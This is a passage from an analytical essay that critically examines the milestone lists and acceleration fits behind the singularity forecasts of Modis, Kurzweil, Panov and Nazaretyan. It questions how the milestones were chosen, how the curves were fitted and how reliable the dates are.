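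This is a plausible reason for acceleration, and it has the advantage of covering biology and history with one mechanism. But it does not explain why the acceleration should be steady. Better inputs might shorten one paradigm to a third of its predecessor's length and the next by only a quarter, as happened between Diakonoff's third and fourth phases. The mechanism also allows for a fixed minimum length, such as the time it takes to train a generation of people, in which case the gaps would never shrink to zero. Panov acknowledges that this is not a deductive, quantitative theory. It does not predict the factor of 3, which Snooks estimated from the record.

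Panov describes Snooks's factor of 3 as the factor by which life, measured as biomass, accelerated through biological and technological change. He considers it close to his own 2.67, says that his calculation confirms the earlier ones with greater precision, and calls the combined result the "Snooks-Panov Algorithm". The agreement is loose, however, because Panov's margin of error is 0.15 and 3 is more than two margins from his value. Snooks's number is also based on biomass and Panov's on the spacing of chosen events, so they are comparable only if each great expansion of life counts as exactly one milestone.

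An acceleration factor also has no meaning apart from its list. Thinning out a regular list changes the factor but not the date, while applying the same factor of 3 to a different list can move the date by thousands of years. Suppose someone recognises only two technological paradigms since the last ice age, farming from about 10,000 years ago and industry from about 1800. With a factor of 3, the time left after 1800 is half the length of the farming era, or about 5,000 years, which puts the singularity around the year 6800. With Panov's last two milestones, in 1830 and 1950, the same factor gives 2010.

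## The milestone list of Modis and Kurzweil

Diakonoff chose his phases himself, so anyone who doubts his judgement can also doubt the pattern. Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, faced the same problem. He first drew up 20 milestones in a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice could be biased. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) therefore combined timelines that other people had compiled, mostly for other purposes. Modis published a popular version in the magazine *The Futurist* in 2003, which is where Kurzweil got the list.

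### Thirteen timelines and 302 dates

The longest of Modis's 13 sources is the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year and has 47 entries. Others came from the American Museum of Natural History, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a symposium on the history of life and several books on human origins. The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent his own list, and Modis added the dates. Modis wrote the thirteenth list himself.

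Only Boyer and Modis set out to name the 25 most significant milestones in the evolution of the universe. Modis argued that the other authors had made the same judgement in choosing what to include. His argument is doubtful for the specialised sources. One book on human origins contributes 23 dates, most of them for fossil primates such as *Gigantopithecus*, because fossil primates are its subject.

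Modis pooled all 302 dates and sorted them into time bins that grow longer towards the past by a constant factor, chosen so that each bin contained one cluster of dates. He took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone, which gave 28 milestones, starting with the Big Bang. The version in *The Futurist* leaves out the Big Bang, and Kurzweil plotted the remaining 27. The table shows about half of them and gives the gap between each one and the next milestone on the full list.

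| No. | Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to next (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Milky Way, first stars | 10 billion | 6 billion |
| 2 | Origin of life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion |
| 5 | Cambrian explosion, plants on land | 430 million | 220 million |
| 8 | First primates, asteroid collision | 54.6 million | 26.1 million |
| 12 | First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million |
| 16 | "Modern humans", first burials | 105,700 | 69,900 |
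| 19 | Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 |
| 21 | Democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 |
| 23 | Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 |
| 24 | Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 |
| 25 | Modern physics, radio, car, aeroplane | 100 | 50 |
| 26 | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 |
| 27 | Internet, human genome | 5 | |

Some dates look odd because they are averages of a cluster. The Cambrian explosion is dated to 430 million years ago, rather than the 530 million in Modis's own list, because its cluster also includes the first land plants and insects. The procedure also groups entries by date rather than by event. The sources put *Homo sapiens* anywhere from 100,000 to 1.7 million years ago, and one dates the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, which places it among the cave paintings. Modis then had to label each cluster, and some labels changed between versions. In *The Futurist*, people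 learn to start fires 19,200 years ago and invent agriculture 11,000 years ago; a later version of the list swaps the two events but keeps the dates.

The bins are a more serious problem, because if they shrink by a constant factor towards the year 2000 and each supplies one milestone, the ages of the milestones will also fall by a roughly constant factor. From the Milky Way to the transistor, the age falls by an average factor of 2.15 per step. Modis did not invent the crowding towards the present, since the sources had to contain dates on every timescale to fill the bins, but the bins make the crowding more even than it would otherwise be.

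The most recent milestones also depend heavily on Modis himself. Of the 12 outside sources, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, in a single entry that combined the growth of technology with the means of self-destruction. Modis gave this as a reason for adding a list of his own. The milestones of 1950 and 1995 come from that list alone, and the gap between them influences a singularity date more than any other gap.

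### How a gap becomes a measure of complexity

Modis was trying to measure complexity, a term he considered vague and unscientific as people then used it. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The reasoning is that a milestone matters more if it changes more, or if the world it creates lasts longer. If all milestones have the same importance I, the complexity that a milestone adds is

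ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔT is the gap to the next milestone. Agriculture lasted 6,093 years before the wheel and writing, and the transistor cluster lasted 45 years before the internet, so the transistor cluster added 135 times as much complexity as agriculture. By the same arithmetic it added 44 million times as much as the origin of life, which few biologists would accept.

In Modis's forecasts, I is almost exactly 1, so his complexity values are effectively the macrodevelopment rate. His claim that complexity has peaked therefore means that milestones have stopped getting closer together. This claim requires a consistent standard for what counts as a milestone, but no theory of complexity.

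Modis defended the assumption of equal importance by keeping only the greatest events. He cited Pareto's rule that 20 per cent of the items account for 80 per cent of the total, and argued that the top events have a high average importance with little spread around it. But in a distribution that follows Pareto's rule, the top fifth is as unequal as the whole, so a few of the greatest events would be far more important than the others.

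### The exponential and logistic fits

Modis fitted two curves to the complexity values, plotting them against milestone number instead of date. In the exponential fit, each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before, so the acceleration factor α is 2.13. Because the curve is exponential in the milestone number rather than in time, this forecast has a singularity date. The gaps between milestones after the internet are 13.4, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 years and so on, which add up to about 25 years.

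The other curve is the bell-shaped slope of a logistic curve. It rises almost exactly like the exponential for most of its length, then peaks and falls symmetrically. Modis found the peak at milestone 27.89 of his 28, or about 1990. The following gaps between milestones are 38, 45, 69 and 124 years, and they keep lengthening.

The 2002 article counts these gaps from 2000, which puts the next milestones in 2038 and 2083. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, counts from 1995, the date of the last milestone, and gets these dates:

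| Milestone after the internet | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis preferred the logistic curve partly because it fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30 per cent for the exponential. Each figure is the chance of a misfit at least as large as the observed one if the curve is right, not the chance that the curve is right. At 30 per cent, the exponential's fit is quite acceptable. The logistic curve also has an extra constant to adjust, which helps it fit. Its improvement would still be respectable if the error bars were sound, but Modis arbitrarily assigned the average error to clusters with only one date, as in the twentieth century.

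The preference for the logistic curve rests largely on the last gap, from 1950 to 1995, which is 45 years on the list. The logistic gives 42 years and the exponential 29. If Modis had dated the internet milestone to 1980, when the personal computer was spreading, the exponential would have fitted this gap almost perfectly. For the previous gap, from 1900 to 1950, both curves give about 61 years, against 50 on the list.

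A single gap that fails to shrink is also weak evidence of a peak, because the same thing happens three times earlier on the list:

- The gap before the asteroid collision is 84 million years, longer than the 71 million before it.
- The 12 million years before the first orangutan are followed by 11.4 million before chimpanzees and humans diverge.
- The 997 years between Greek democracy and the fall of Rome are followed by 901 years before the Renaissance.

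Each time, the next gap was about a quarter to a third as long. Modis had noticed this unevenness and drew seven small S-curves through the data by eye, from a "cosmic" one to a "scientific" one. He also observed that complexity had grown at a fairly constant rate during the twentieth century. He expected the next step to lead downwards, but another rise had followed each of the six earlier steps.

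His other reason was common sense. On the exponential curve, turning points as great as the transistor would come five days apart within 25 years, and people still alive in 2026 would have witnessed "all the change that can ever take place". This is a good argument that the exponential must fail at some point, but it does not show that it had already begun to fail in 1990, since the curve could have held for several more milestones.

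A reviewer told Modis about a list of 13 "critical transitions" by Richard Coren. Modis fitted a logistic curve to it and found a peak around 1860, which he considered exceptionally good, though fortuitous, agreement with 1990. The peak falls between the last two entries, printing and the digital computer, which are 500 years apart on Coren's list, so the data barely constrain its date.

### What happened after 2002

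The exponential forecast failed, at least with the dates Modis gave it. In an update also called *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he pointed out that milestones due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared. He made the same point about all five in the later paper with the table of dates. It is hard to find five events between 2009 and 2021 that each compare with nuclear energy or the discovery of DNA's structure, though the smartphone of 2007 might count as the first milestone.

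The logistic forecast has also been inaccurate. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (Modis) adds AI as the latest milestone, and *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) dates it to 2023, ten years before the logistic date and fourteen years after the exponential one. The gap since the internet is 28 years, the shortest on the list, whereas the logistic curve of 2002 allowed no gap shorter than about 38 years. After the twentieth-century stall, the gaps began to shorten again, as they had after the three earlier stalls, but this time they shortened less.

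For the 2025 article, Modis rebuilt the list as 14 milestones, drawn from 128 dates and beginning with the control of fire 700,000 years ago. He kept the lists by Sagan and Boyer, along with his own, which he now credited to himself and the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. He added 25 milestones from ChatGPT after checking and editing them. He also wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, two of whom suggested one or two additions each, as did two other scientists. ChatGPT's choice of milestones was presumably based on existing timelines, so its list is a weak check on them.

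The new logistic curve peaks at about milestone 13.7 of 14, or roughly 2015. This is about 25 years later than in the first study, and in both studies the peak fell just before the last milestone on the list. A true peak should stay in place as new data arrive. Modis nevertheless considers his old conclusion reinforced. He now expects the next milestone in 2050–2052, perhaps a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

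If the gaps instead keep shrinking by a factor of 2.13, the next milestone is due in about 2036, so the two forecasts will be easy to tell apart. With the same factor, adding AI to the list delays the singularity by 13 years. The shortcut formula from the first section gives 2035 for a list that ends in 1995 after a gap of 45 years, and 2048 for one that ends in 2023 after a gap of 28 years. The date is later because AI, although early by Modis's forecast, came too late to maintain the old rate of shrinking.

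Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, repeats the forecast for about 2050 but presents the milestone method as a heuristic rather than a precise measurement. He compares the complexity curve with the yearly growth of world population, which in his fit peaked in 1997, and finds that population growth leads complexity by 23 to 25 years. He suggests this is the time a newborn needs to grow up and begin contributing, an idea similar to Kremer's that more people produce more inventions. But the recent part of the complexity curve is based on only a handful of milestones, and the last one has no complexity value until another follows, so the lag depends mainly on the shape of the curve he chose.

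In a 2012 book chapter, Modis himself asked whether the milestones might seem to crowd together only because people remember recent events better than distant ones. He recalled being told that Facebook was as important as the internet, and wondered whether anyone would know of either in a thousand years. If the crowding is only a matter of perception, an observer in any century would see the milestones converge on their own time.

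In the 2025 article, Modis answers his own doubt by arguing that events of the highest importance should survive in memory. He adds that the milestones since the Renaissance largely determine his fit, and that this period is too short for people to have forgotten any great ones. This defends the recent dates, but in doing so he concedes that hundreds of thousands of years of data have little bearing on whether there is a peak, and six milestones are few for locating one.

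### Where Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 come from

Before he used Modis's list, Kurzweil (2001) had argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that the rate of "paradigm shifts", his term for milestones in technology, was doubling about every ten years, and that this acceleration was itself growing exponentially. Even growth of this kind never reaches infinity at a finite date, and Kurzweil accepted this, writing that in mathematical terms there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". He used "Singularity" to mean a stretch of the curve so steep that people without enhanced brains could not follow it.

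Modis's list gives little support for a doubling every ten years. Between the 50-year gap that began in 1900 and the 45-year gap that began in 1950, the rate of milestones rose by only 11 per cent. So small a rise over half a century is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's description, even allowing for his view that the doubling was slower in the past.

In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) plotted the list as "Canonical Milestones", alongside other charts of the same kind. The chart shows the time to the next event against the time before the present, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line. A line with a slope of 1 means that each gap is a fixed fraction of the time from that milestone to the present. The gaps would then shrink to zero at the present, whenever the chart was drawn. To get a future date from the list, Kurzweil would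 have had to fit t*, as Korotayev later did.

Korotayev is puzzled that Kurzweil explained a mathematical singularity, with a diagram of its curve, a few pages after these charts and did not notice that the charts followed the same curve. Kurzweil had already ruled out a literal infinity in the 2001 essay, which makes this less surprising.

Kurzweil gives the date of 2045 in the book's third chapter, on computing capacity, under the heading "Setting a Date for the Singularity". He estimated that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform about 10^26. From the falling cost of computing, he projected that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars, his figure for yearly spending, would then buy 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He judged this change profound enough to call the Singularity.

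The billion in this calculation is a threshold that Kurzweil chose, and no quantity goes to infinity. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, as he thought it did in 2001, a threshold of a thousand would have given a date about twenty years earlier. The underlying data are prices and speeds of machines. For the 2001 essay, he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century and found that it had doubled every three years until 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. *The Singularity Is Near* would give the same date without the milestone charts. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* also traces Kurzweil's forecast to more than a century of progress in computing.

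Kurzweil made a separate forecast that a machine would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He expected $1,000 of hardware to match the brain by about 2020, and thought researchers would need most of another decade to work out the software, largely by studying the brain. He published the date in 1999, before Modis's list existed. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to convince human judges that it is a person.

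Kurzweil repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

Korotayev fitted a curve to milestones in the history of life and got a singularity date of 2029. He describes this as identical to the date Kurzweil had most recently proposed, citing a report from 2016. But Kurzweil's 2029 was a forecast of when engineers would build human-level AI, and he still put the Singularity in 2045. Human-level AI in 2029 would confirm Kurzweil's forecast, but it would not be evidence that the gaps between milestones shrink to zero that year.

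## Panov's scaling law of planetary evolution

As Korotayev points out, Panov fitted a singularity date to a list of milestones in 2003, and he published the result in 2004 and 2005. Kurzweil used a different list and never fitted a date to it. In a 2019 obituary of the psychologist Akop Nazaretyan, Panov recalled that he took up the subject in 2002 through the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Nazaretyan's book on crises of civilisation had astonished him, and it gave him a theory of what counts as a milestone, which Modis lacked.

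### Nineteen milestones, or twenty

The table gives the dates from Panov's 2005 English paper. The gaps use the midpoint of any date range. The last column shows each gap divided by the next one.

| No. | Milestone | Date | Gap to next (years) | Ratio to next gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 2.5 billion | 2.7 |
| 1 | Oxygen crisis, rise of cells with nuclei | 1.5 billion years ago | 930 million | 2.8 |
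| 2 | Cambrian explosion | 570 million years ago | 335 million | 2.0 |
| 3 | Reptiles lead on land | 235 million years ago | 169 million | 4.0 |
| 4 | Dinosaurs die out, mammals lead | 66 million years ago | 42 million | 2.2 |
| 5 | Many new kinds of ape | 24 million years ago | 19.5 million | 7.1 |
| 6 | Human line separates from the apes | 4–5 million years ago | 2.75 million | 2.6 |
| 7 | *Homo habilis*, first stone tools | 1.5–2 million years ago | 1.05 million | 3.5 |
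| 8 | *Homo erectus*, fire | 700,000 years ago | 300,000 | 1.1 |
| 9 | Standardised, symmetrical stone tools | 400,000 years ago | 275,000 | 3.2 |
| 10 | Neanderthal culture, burials | 100,000–150,000 years ago | 85,000 | 2.9 |
| 11 | Modern humans lead, art spreads | 40,000 years ago | 29,500 | 5.9 |
| 12 | Farming | 9,000–12,000 years ago | 5,000 | 1.8 |
| 13 | Cities, states, writing | 4000–3000 BC | 2,750 | 2.2 |
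| 14 | Iron, empires, Axial Age | 750 BC | 1,250 | 1.3 |
| 15 | Middle Ages | AD 500 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 16 | First industrial revolution: manufacture, printing | 1500 | 330 | 2.8 |
| 17 | Second industrial revolution: steam, electricity | 1830 | 120 | 2.9 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 1950 | 41 | |
| 19 | Collapse of the communist bloc, global information networks | 1991 | | |

The last milestone appears only in the Russian version. The ratios average 2.7, but they range from 1.1 to 7.1, and only about a third are between 2.5 and 3.

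Panov cites Diakonoff for all seven milestones from farming to 1950, but Diakonoff defined his phases by weapons and values, not by crises. Diakonoff began his last phase with the hydrogen bomb, whereas Panov gives nearly the same date to the moment when most people in industrial countries worked with information or in services.

### What qualifies as a milestone

Nazaretyan wanted to explain why evolution produces more complex systems as well as better adapted ones. In Panov's summary of the theory, a living system or a society stays far from equilibrium by constantly working on its surroundings, which degrades them and eventually brings a crisis on the system itself. Most systems then decline or collapse, but a few escape by moving to a more complex way of life, and these are the ones that leave a history.

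Panov turned this into a test, set out in a letter that Tsirel quotes. A milestone must have an old leader of evolution and a new one, such as two types of organism or two ways of producing food. The old leader must have caused the crisis, which rules out a chance meteorite. The new leader must already have existed as "surplus diversity", meaning forms that played no great part in the old order. The old leader must also survive in a lesser role. In one of his examples, farming, hunters became so effective that they killed off their prey, some people already grew plants for ritual purposes, and hunting continued after farming had taken over.

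The oxygen crisis seems to fit best. Bacteria without nuclei were the only life on Earth for more than two billion years. Some of them, the cyanobacteria, released oxygen, which poisoned many of the others. Cells with nuclei (eukaryotes) already existed and could live with oxygen, so they became dominant. The older bacteria became confined to places without oxygen, where they still live.

Panov's date for the crisis, 1.5 billion years ago, falls between two rises of oxygen and matches neither. Geologists put the first large rise, the Great Oxidation Event, at about 2.4 billion years ago. The second came between roughly 800 and 540 million years ago, and would suit Panov's name for the event, the "Neoproterozoic revolution". If the crisis came with the first rise, there is no fossil evidence that the new leader, the eukaryotes, existed yet, because their oldest widely accepted fossils are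 only about 1.65 billion years old. Eukaryotes did exist 1.5 billion years ago, but the poisoning was long past by then. Microbes also leave few fossils, so the mass death of bacteria is largely inferred from the fact that oxygen is toxic to them.

The industrial revolution is securely dated, but the crisis behind it is hard to identify. Panov's *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations* traces the change to an agrarian crisis in the late Middle Ages. Science had existed since antiquity as a minor way of gaining knowledge, alongside philosophy and religion. It helped to overcome the crisis and then became a leading force in the first industrial revolution. Nazaretyan blamed the crisis on farming itself, applying what Panov calls the law of delayed dysfunction. Under this law, every advance eventually causes a new crisis, though not necessarily the next one. Here the delay is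 about ten thousand years, with several other milestones in between. A rule that allows such delays is easy to satisfy, because almost any crisis is partly caused by some earlier success.

Tsirel considers the criteria excellent but doubts that Panov's list meets them. He says that a self-inflicted crisis is at best a plausible hypothesis for every milestone on the list, and a very shaky one for some. If the industrial revolution began with James Watt's steam engine, the problems behind it were a shortage of wood in England and the inefficiency of Thomas Newcomen's earlier pumps, some of which stayed in use until the end of the nineteenth century. Tsirel does not think these amounted to a crisis of world civilisation. He adds that industrial revolutions had begun earlier, in the ancient world and in Southern Song China, but had broken off. The crises of those times passed without a transition,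 and nobody then suspected that one had been possible.

The objection is strong, though it does not affect the other criteria. Coal was a minor fuel before it became a major one, farming survived in a lesser role, and a growing economy that runs out of wood has caused its own problem. Scale is missing, and without a minimum size for the crisis, hundreds of local shortages would pass the test. The historian would then have to choose the important ones by their consequences.

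The extinction of the dinosaurs seems to fail the test, because most geologists attribute it to an asteroid impact, and Panov rules out accidents of that kind in his letter. For the previous change, when reptiles replaced amphibians, Panov (2017) suggests a self-inflicted cause in *Prebiological Panspermia and the Hypothesis of the Self-Consistent Galaxy Origin of Life*, namely that living things had filled every niche on land. But the usual explanation for the mass extinction at that time is volcanic eruptions in Siberia.

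Trubitsyn disputes the milestones from human history. The fall of the Western Roman Empire and the birth of Islam had little effect even on China and none on the Americas, so they can hardly mark a change for humanity as a single system. He also argues that medieval societies did not have much more productive power than ancient ones. Panov was aware of the European bias and spread the date of this milestone over two centuries in the Russian version, but that does not answer the objection. Leaving out the Middle Ages milestone would raise the average α from about 2.7 to 2.9. Panov conceded that the choice of milestones was "not simple and not entirely unambiguous", because no definition of a new phase is independent of expert opinion.

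### The fit and the number e

Panov adjusted the three constants in his rule, α, t* and T, until the sequence came as close as possible to his list, and obtained

α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15

On Panov's logarithmic plot, the milestones typically differ from the straight line by a factor of about 1.4. This is small compared with the fall in the time remaining before the singularity, from four billion years to 54 years.

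Panov thought it "funny" that α is so close to e, the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718). If α were exactly e, the natural logarithm of the time remaining would fall by exactly 1 at each milestone. This would simplify some formulas, but no theory predicts it. The margin of error, from 2.52 to 2.82, also includes many other numbers. If every second milestone were removed, α would be about 7.1 and the resemblance would disappear.

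Tsirel suspects that the value comes from psychology. People confidently judge two intervals to be of different orders of size only when one is at least 2.5 to 3 times as long as the other, and he thinks Panov and Diakonoff unconsciously spaced their milestones by this standard. Similarly, geologists often rank blocks of rock by size in steps of a factor of about three. This explanation is reasonable for the average but incomplete, since a third of the ratios in Panov's list are below 2.5.

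### Errors of 30 per cent, and larger ones

Panov wrote that any date on the list could safely move by up to 30 per cent of its age, and for α he was right. An error of that size shifts a point on the logarithmic plot by only about a quarter of the distance between neighbouring milestones. In the worst case, the first nine milestones would all be 30 per cent older than he thought and the last nine all 30 per cent younger. With t* fixed at 2004, this would change α by only about 0.13, which is within his margin.

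The singularity date is less robust. Thirty per cent of the age of the 1950 milestone is about 16 years. With α at 2.67, the shortcut formula gives 2022 for the list that ends in 1950. Moving the information revolution to 1934 changes the result to 1996, and moving it to 1966 changes the result to 2047. Such a shift is plausible, because different countries became service economies in different decades.

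Several of the early dates are also wrong by more than 30 per cent. Panov took some of them from a 1975 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and research on human origins has advanced a great deal since his sources were published.

| Event | Panov's date (years ago) | Current date (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| First large rise of oxygen | 1.5 billion | about 2.4 billion |
| Start of the Cambrian | 570 million | about 540 million |
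| Start of the Mesozoic | 235 million | 252 million |
| Start of the Cenozoic | 66 million | 66 million |
| Start of the Neogene | 24 million | 23 million |
| Start of the Quaternary | 4–5 million | 2.6 million |
| First stone tools | 1.5–2 million | at least 2.6 million |
| *Homo erectus* | 700,000 | about 2 million |
| First symmetrical hand axes | 400,000 | about 1.8 million |

The dates of the boundaries between geological periods are still well supported, except for the start of the Quaternary. Panov tied that boundary to the separation of the human line from the apes, which most researchers now place at least six million years ago, so one date cannot fit both events.

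Putting all the current dates into the fit changes α by only about 0.02, but the gaps no longer shrink steadily. With the oxygen crisis at 2.4 billion years ago, the first gap is 1.6 billion years and the second nearly 1.9 billion, so evolution slows down at the start. The beginning of the Quaternary and the first stone tools fall at about the same time, which leaves no gap between milestones 6 and 7. The hand axes then follow *Homo erectus* within a few hundred thousand years, and more than 1.6 million years pass before the Neanderthal milestone. Because α barely changes when the gaps change this much, the fit cannot be good evidence that they shrank steadily.

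Panov could reply that someone applying his criteria to the new dates would choose somewhat different events, such as the first regular use of fire instead of the first *Homo erectus*. He may be right, but the choice would then depend on knowing roughly where the next milestone should fall.

### 2004 or 2015

Panov gave more than one singularity date. Trubitsyn quotes the 2005 Russian paper, *The Singular Point of History*, as placing the limit of the sequence in 2000–2030, and also reports this range as about 2015 ± 15 years. A Spanish summary by Belda also gives 2015, with an error of 15 to 20 years, and an α of 2.67 ± 0.1. According to Belda, Panov regarded the 2000–2030 range as stable even if some milestone dates were uncertain. The English estimate covers 1989–2019, which overlaps the Russian range by 19 years but has already passed.

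The extra milestone of 1991 probably accounts for much of the difference. An equally weighted least-squares fit to the logarithms, using the midpoints in the table, puts t* at about 1988 for the 19 milestones of the English list. That is at the early edge of Panov's margin, so he presumably used slightly different dates or weights. Adding the 1991 milestone, a single political event, moves t* some 18 years later, to about 2006. Korotayev, who also used the 1991 date, later obtained 2027 with a different fitting method.

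Panov's test also seems to exclude 1991. The Soviet economy may well have caused its own crisis, and market economies existed beforehand, but they were already the leading system in 1950. Few historians would rank the end of the Cold War with the invention of farming. Trubitsyn questions whether it belongs on a list with the origin of life, and suspects that every generation finds its own time exceptional.

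### The end of a pattern

Panov called the singularity "only a mathematical artifact" and did not expect evolution to become infinitely fast. He concluded that a pattern which had lasted four billion years was ending, and that history would have to take a different course. He called the coming crisis "a crisis of crises" because it would end the whole sequence of ever shorter phases, whereas each earlier crisis had ended only one phase. From his analysis he could rule out the acceleration continuing as before, but could not predict what would happen instead.

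Panov described his scaling law as a summary of observations, not a theory, and wrote that it could not support serious predictions about the distant future or the very distant past. He nevertheless extended the line back beyond the origin of life, as a hypothesis about other planets.

The conclusion follows if the pattern was real and still held in the late twentieth century. But the break could come at any time before t*, and it might be no more dramatic than a gap longer than the last. If the sequence had continued from 1991 towards 2015, further milestones would have been due in 2006, 2012 and 2014. Trubitsyn observed in 2023 that 2015 had passed without any upheaval on the scale of the rise of mammals or the invention of farming. This is consistent with Panov's prediction, which was only that the pattern would end, but it is also what we would expect if the pattern had come from the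 choice of milestones.

In his later article, Panov repeats the date of 2004 ± 15 but describes the singularity as a period lasting roughly the first half of the twenty-first century. This makes the claim harder to test, since a change in the laws of history could come as late as 2050 and still fit the claim.

Panov thought the growth of science might be what was coming to an end. The numbers of scientists, publications and discoveries had been doubling every 10 to 15 years, which could not go on for long. He took this argument from the novelist Stanisław Lem, who in the 1960s expected the growth of science to stop between 1990 and 2030. Panov noted that the growth in the number of scientists had already slowed, and that each new problem cost more to solve than the last. The United States had cancelled a giant particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993. Panov expected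 science to survive but to lose its leading role to some other cultural activity, much as hunting had given way to farming.

Panov did not think the new leader would be a machine. In the slides for a 2018 talk, he concluded that nothing pointed to strong artificial intelligence in the foreseeable future, a judgement that progress since then has made hard to defend. By his own criteria, whatever takes over from science should already exist in a marginal form, but they can't be used to identify it until the crisis is over.

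## Nazaretyan's turning point in the mid-twenty-first century

Akop Nazaretyan (1948–2019), whose book had prompted Panov's calculation, directed a centre for megahistory and forecasting at the Institute of Oriental Studies in Moscow. After Panov first presented his result at an astronomy seminar in November 2003, Nazaretyan spent much of the next fifteen years bringing it to historians and, he hoped, politicians. He wrote about it in the flagship journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences and in several English-language journals. *The Polyfurcation Century* (Nazaretyan, 2018), which began as a commission from the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm, proposed an international teaching programme based partly on Panov's result. By then he was presenting the result as one of three independent calculations that put a great turning point around the middle of this century.

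### One history since the Big Bang

Nazaretyan distinguished three kinds of large-scale history. World history, which took shape in the late eighteenth century, covers human societies since the Palaeolithic. Global history, which dates from the first half of the twentieth century, covers how life and then culture transformed the Earth. Its founders, such as the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, believed that the universe as a whole did not change, so their accounts did not extend beyond the solar system. After cosmologists found that the universe also has a history, the third kind, megahistory, could treat all of this history as one process.

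Nazaretyan described the direction of this process as "moving away from the natural state", which is the disorder that physics makes most probable. He thought that evolution slowed down for the first few billion years after the Big Bang, then began to accelerate about 10 billion years ago, after exploding stars had scattered heavy elements through space. The lists of Panov and Kurzweil cover only the period of acceleration.

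Some historians, such as Toynbee, saw separate civilisations. Nazaretyan replied that they were looking too closely, and that from further away humanity evolves as a whole while the lead passes from region to region. That is a fair reason to study long trends, but a distant view also gives the historian more freedom in choosing the milestones.

### Techno-humanitarian balance

Nazaretyan's best-known idea is the law of techno-humanitarian balance, which holds that the more powerful a society's weapons and tools of production are, the better its restraints on behaviour must be if it is to survive. He started from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's argument that well-armed animals have strong instincts against killing their own kind. Early humans had stone choppers but no matching instinct. Nazaretyan supposed that the groups that survived did so partly because they irrationally feared the revenge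 of the dead.

He expressed the law as a ratio:

internal sustainability = f₁(R)/f₂(T)

R is the quality of a society's cultural restraints, T is its technological power, and f₁ and f₂ are functions he did not specify. Resistance to outside shocks, by contrast, rises with T. A technologically advanced society copes better with droughts and invaders, but a bad leader or a warlike public mood can ruin it more easily.

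Nazaretyan (2009), in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes*, applied the law to seven turning points:

| Revolution | Date | Crisis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palaeolithic | 2.5–1.2 million years ago | Stone tools make killing easy | Fear of the dead, care for the disabled |
| Upper Palaeolithic | 40,000–35,000 years ago | Unclear | Better speech, rock art |
| Neolithic | 10th–8th millennia BC | Hunters wipe out large animals | Farming, tribute instead of massacre |
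| Urban | 5th–3rd millennia BC | Bronze tools, competition for land | Writing, first legal documents |
| Axial | Mid-first millennium BC | Cheap iron weapons, mass armies | Universal ideas of good and evil |
| Industrial | 18th–19th centuries | Ruined land, epidemics, bloody wars | Industry, humanism, education |
| Information | Mid-20th century | Weapons a million times stronger than a century before | Nuclear restraint, environmental agreements |

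Nazaretyan inferred that people caused a growing share of their own crises, and that these crises came at ever shorter intervals. Panov (2023), in *Akop Nazaretyan's contributions to the big history research*, explains that the intervals shorten because a more advanced system acts more intensely on its surroundings, so it degrades them faster and reaches its next crisis sooner. Panov credits Nazaretyan with reaching this conclusion before anyone had confirmed the acceleration with numbers.

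However, the argument does not produce a date. The time to the next crisis depends on how fast people damage their surroundings and on how much damage the surroundings can absorb. If farmers do three times as much damage a year as hunters, but farmland can absorb three times as much before it fails, the gap between crises stays the same. Nazaretyan held that each revolution had widened humanity's ecological niche, so both the rate of damage and the capacity to absorb it grow. Panov's rule requires the rate to outgrow the capacity by the same factor every time, and the theory does not explain why it should.

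### The "Snooks–Panov vertical"

According to Nazaretyan's 2017 article, Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil worked independently, with different sources and mathematics, and all found that the gaps between milestones shrink in a strict progression. They then extended the curve and reached a "unanimous" result, a singularity around the middle of the twenty-first century. *The Polyfurcation Century* calls the result "nearly unanimous" and the singularity "Snooks – Panov's Vertical", because a graph of the macrodevelopment rate turns straight upwards there.

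Nazaretyan relied heavily on this supposed law. He pointed out that the great transitions had followed one another as if on a schedule while continents drifted, volcanoes erupted and meteorites fell. He concluded that their causes could not be external, and therefore that an asteroid could not have killed the dinosaurs. But the gaps on Panov's list shrink so unevenly that an asteroid could have set the date of one milestone without visibly disturbing the pattern. Anyone who rejects the asteroid explanation also has to account for the physical evidence of the impact, including a huge crater in Mexico.

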